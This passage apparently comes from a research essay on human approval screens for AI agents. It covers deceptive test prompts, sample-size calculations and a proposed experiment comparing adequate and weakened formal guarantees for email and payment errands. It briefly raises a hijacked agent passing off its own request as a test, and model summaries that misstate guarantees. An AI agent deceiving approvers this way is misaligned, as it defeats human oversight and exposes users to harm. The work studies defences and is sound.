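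It is awkward to deceive people in order to test whether they can give informed consent. In a laboratory, researchers can tell participants beforehand that they won't learn the full purpose until the end, then explain it and let them withdraw their data. Users of a real product haven't agreed to any of this. A provider should at least tell them that some requests will be tests, get their agreement, and make sure that no answer to a test can run anything or lose their work. The warning is worth giving even though it will make people more alert.

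Users who know that some approval requests are tests might mistake a real attack for a test and approve it out of curiosity. A hijacked agent could also describe its own request as a test. Only the approval service should be able to reveal that a request was a test, and only after the user has answered.

Employers who use the scores as airports do, to pick out people who need retraining, may blame users for the faults of the screen. An airport screener is paid to look for guns all day, but an accountant whose agent interrupts forty times a day has other work to do. Lying to users about their performance would also take deception too far. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that false feedback helped people find rare targets, but it would give users good reason to distrust everything else on the screen.

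### How many decisions a test needs

Take the gap in unsafe approvals between the full log and CCL. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, a study needs this many unsafe decisions per screen:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.325 and p₂ = 0.242, n is about 460 decisions per screen. The CCL study had 120 per screen. Even if those decisions had been independent, the study would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

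The formula assumes independent decisions, but one person's decisions resemble each other. If each person makes m unsafe decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions as the formula gives. With six unsafe decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2, so the study would need about 920 unsafe decisions per screen, or roughly 155 people instead of 20.

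Showing that a screen doesn't block useful work takes even more data. Suppose the true approval rate for harmless requests is about 87% on both screens. Ruling out a drop of more than five percentage points would take about 710 independent decisions on harmless requests per screen.

### A proposed experiment

Nobody has run the test proposed below. It would measure whether people's approvals change when the guarantee changes, and whether this depends on the text they read.

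About 620 people who use email but don't write software would each see one of four versions of the approval screen:

- the formal guarantee
- a sentence from a fixed template
- a summary by a language model that sees the formal guarantee but not the request, as in claimcheck
- the template sentence followed by the worst case that the guarantee allows

Each person would supervise twelve errands. The instructions would state what counts as going wrong, such as Bob getting more than one email or anyone else getting any. Each errand would have an adequate guarantee and a weakened one, and each person would see one of the two, chosen at random so that they see six of each kind overall. Most of the pairs could use terms that clauz3 already has.

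| Errand | Adequate guarantee | Weakened guarantee | What the weakness allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email Bob once | Only Bob, at most one email | Only Bob | Forty emails to Bob |
| Email Ann and Bob once each | Only Ann and Bob, nobody twice | Only Ann and Bob, at most two emails | Two emails to Ann |
| Send Bob a short note | Only Bob, once, up to 500 characters | Only Bob, once, up to 50,000 characters | A customer list |
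| Pay a card bill of up to $500 | Pays only the card, up to $500 | Pays only the card, up to $5,000 | Ten times the bill |

The screen would hide the program, and people would know that the simulated agent will do the worst thing its guarantee allows. They would lose the same part of their payment for approving a weakened guarantee as for refusing an adequate one.

Researchers should take two steps before anyone takes part. First, they should compare the summaries for each pair of guarantees, because a model might write "This program emails Bob your report" for both. No reader could tell the guarantees apart from those summaries, so the summaries would be at fault. Second, they should finalize the list of worst cases before writing the pairs. If the list contained exactly the weaknesses in the test, the fourth version would have an unfair advantage.

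The main measure is how much less often people approve the weakened guarantees than the adequate ones, reported with d′ and readiness to approve. After a few of the decisions, people would answer a question whose correct answer a solver has computed, and say how sure they are. At the end, they would see some pairs of guarantees side by side and choose the safer one in each, a format that Siu and colleagues suggest. Someone who chooses correctly there, after approving a guarantee with a similar weakness when it was shown alone, could see the difference but wasn't looking for it.

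A second stage would test the formal guarantee and the best of the other versions for three weeks. Each participant would see 40 requests a day for 15 working days, and six of the 600 would have weakened guarantees. Participants would know that about 1% are bad, and the penalty for a wrong approval would now be 99 times the penalty for a wrong refusal. That keeps β at 1, as in the first stage, so researchers couldn't explain a rise in unsafe approvals as a sensible response to the rarity of bad requests. In the last week, a few summaries would contradict their guarantees, and participants could open the formal text with one click. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* calls for a study of wrong summaries like these. Researchers should score them separately, since a reader who trusts a false summary hasn't misread anything.

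The test would give good evidence of informed approval if people approved about 90% of the adequate guarantees and at most 20% of the weakened ones (a d′ of about 2.1), answered most of the questions correctly, and still did both in the third week. The 20% limit is a judgement, and it would be far too high for an agent that controls a company's bank account.

If people approved the weakened guarantees almost as often as the adequate ones, say within ten percentage points, that would be strong evidence against informed approval, because their decisions would depend little on what was guaranteed. If they answered the questions correctly but still approved the weakened guarantees, clearer wording probably wouldn't help. If only the version that showed the worst case worked, that would suggest people can judge consequences that software has worked out for them, but not the guarantee itself.

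Even a good result would show only how the screen performs under favourable conditions, because the participants know exactly what would count as going wrong, while real users often haven't decided that.
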